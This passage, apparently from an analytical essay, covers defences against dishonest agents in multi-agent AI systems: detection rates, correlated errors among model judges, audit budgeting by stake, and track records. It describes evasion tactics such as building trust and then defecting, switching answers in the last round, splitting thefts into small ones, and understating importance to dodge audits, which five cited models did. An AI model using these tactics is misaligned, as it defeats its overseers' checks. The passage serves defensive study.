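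Feng and Pan report close to 100% detection within two rounds in their abstract, but 85.9% to 92.1% in their detailed comparison, depending on the benchmark. Two earlier defences scored between 68% and 79%. The detector missed 9% to 14% of adversaries and wrongly accused 8% to 13% of honest agents. If the misses are independent, at least one of three adversaries escapes detection in 25% to 36% of debates.

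The adversaries tried to mislead the group from the start of the debate. Feng and Pan argue that repeated scoring would also catch an agent that introduces distortions gradually, but they didn't test this. An agent could instead argue honestly until the last round and then change its answer, leaving no later round in which the others could ignore it. The ranking rule also removes the lowest-scoring agents every round, even when every agent is honest.

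### Different models with the same blind spot

MiniRep and SentinelNet both work better when the honest agents don't all make the same mistake. MiniRep's cap on clone groups deals with one source of shared mistakes. If the highest-weighted of $n$ clones has weight $w$, the whole group can have at most

$$w\,[1+0.15(\sqrt{n}-1)]$$

This cap stops an attacker from gaining much by running many copies of one model. But suppose seven honest agents share a model, three attackers run on three different ones, and all ten agents have equal weight. Under the cap, the honest agents together count as 1.25 agents and the attackers as three, so the attackers win the vote. MiniRep's agreement score also counts the honest agents as one source, which again favours the attackers' false answer. An operator who uses this cap should therefore spread its own agents over several models.

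Different models can also share blind spots that the cap doesn't cover. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors by models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges among $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ is

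$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This comes to 1.4 for the three models, although MiniRep's cap would count them as three. Three Gemini models had a lower correlation, 0.42, so a shared provider was not the main cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more correlation between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, so agreement may become less informative as models improve.

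Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. This would reveal blind spots that honest agents share but not a conspiracy, because attackers that are still building their records have no reason to make the same mistakes.

### Checking most where a mistake costs most

A careful check may require a human expert or an hour of computing, so an operator usually can't check everything. One approach is to check trusted agents less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that hand tasks to one another, in which greater trust lets the delegating party spend less on monitoring and verification. This saves money when the agent is honest, but it also lets a patient attacker build trust and then defect when it is checked less.

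Under the framework, an agent with a good reputation can get standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would instead get access only for the task at hand, with approval from a human or another party where appropriate.

Suppose an operator can check only 100 of 1,000 tasks, of which ten are worth $10,000 each and the rest $10 each. If it picks tasks at random, a saboteur that lies on one of the $10,000 tasks escapes the check 90% of the time. If it checks the least trusted agents first, a saboteur with a good record may escape every time. If it checks all ten $10,000 tasks, it has 90 checks left for the others, and an unchecked lie can cost at most $10. An attacker might split one large theft into many small ones, so the operator should also limit the total value of each agent's unchecked work.

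For a profit-seeker, the necessary rate of checking depends on the possible gain. Suppose a check always catches a false answer before it does harm, and the operator then dismisses the agent. If one betrayal would gain the agent $G$ and its career is worth $V$, betrayal is unprofitable when the chance of a check is at least

$$\frac{G}{G+V}$$

The code reviewer that earns $2 a review has a career worth $40:

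| Gain from one betrayal | Necessary rate of checking |
|---|---|
| $1 | 2.4% |
| $10 | 20% |
| $30 | 43% |
| $100 | 71% |
| $10,000 | 99.6% |

Random checks can therefore deter small frauds without covering every answer, but an answer worth $10,000 to the reviewer needs a check practically every time. If the check catches only half of false answers, even checking every answer deters gains of no more than $40. Dismissal doesn't deter a saboteur, so checking 43% of its answers stops only 43% of its false ones.

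Lower-stakes tasks still need some unpredictable checks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by suspicious behaviour, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found in experiments that checking one randomly chosen type of claim in an agent's report worked about as well as checking all four. The paper attributes this to deterrence, so the result may not apply to an agent that doesn't mind getting caught.

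An agent must not be able to control how closely the operator checks it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers, and a verifier with a limited budget checked some of these reports. If the verifier concentrated on the parts that a model called important, the model could avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between honest reporting and this tactic, depending on the rule for choosing checks. The remedy was to reserve part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report.

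An agent that labels its own code changes as "minor" or "critical" has the same incentive to understate their importance. The operator could instead set the stake from facts the agent doesn't control, such as the size of a payment or the systems a change affects. The operator could still use the agent's label to increase checking, but never to reduce it.

A resource-intensive check is also more useful if it produces evidence that others can examine. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that examines an agent's finished work and returns a verdict with its evidence. On 445 records of agents doing command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best competing method that uses a language model as verifier. In one case, a program had earned full reward but violated a condition stated in the task. The system produced a counterexample that anyone could run and that would be valid whatever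 the agent's track record.

### What a record adds to a check

If checking an answer takes little effort and the check is never wrong, the operator can accept any answer that passes, whichever agent gave it. The operator then needs track records only to decide which agent to ask first. If attempts are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 1.7.

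An agent's record matters more when the check is fallible. With the check from the start of this section, an answer that passes is 98% likely to be right if it comes from an agent with 90% accuracy, and 88% likely if the agent's accuracy is 60%. But if the agent's accuracy is 99%, even an answer that fails is 86% likely to be right. That is reasonable for an honest agent, whose failed answers are mostly false alarms. It is dangerous with an attacker that earned its 99% on easy questions, because its record will outweigh a failed check when it lies.

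A simple remedy is to cap the accuracy that a track record can establish. If the operator treats every agent as at most 90% accurate, an answer that fails the check has at most a 36% chance of being right, and the operator can reject it or examine it more closely. This loses some accuracy when the best agents are more than 90% accurate.

In the three-agent example, the records do more harm than good. If the agents had equal weights, the attacker's false answer would win only when it passed the check and the true one failed, which happens 1% of the time. With the records, it wins 24% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't show how often adding a record to a check helps, because MiniRep used the verifier's marks before each vote as well as after, while the other methods received them only afterward. A fairer test would also let an equal-weight vote use the marks before choosing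 an answer. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run MiniRep without its historical weights.

### When nobody can check the answer in time

Some answers can't be checked reliably when the decision is made. A forecast may take a month to prove right or wrong, and experts may disagree about a legal strategy or a treatment. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) notes that existing verifiers work well on some tasks but don't directly address open-ended, high-stakes decisions. It proposes checking an agent's steps against professional guidelines. This may catch departures from standard practice, but a dishonest recommendation can still follow the guidelines.

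Agents' answers can be compared on almost any question, but agreement is a weak substitute for checking whether an answer is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A check based on agreement would often have approved the shared mistake and treated the model that was right as suspect.

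The operator then has only the agent's record, which a patient attacker can build, and limits on what any one answer can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says the system can hand a failed task to another agent if the damage is reversible, but should stop at once or call in a human if the task is critical and irreversible. Those responses come after someone notices a failure, so an answer that nobody can check also needs a limit set in advance. For example, an operator can't check a trading agent's forecast today, but it can refuse to risk more than $1,000 on it until the outcome is known. The limit works only if it also applies to the agent with the best record.
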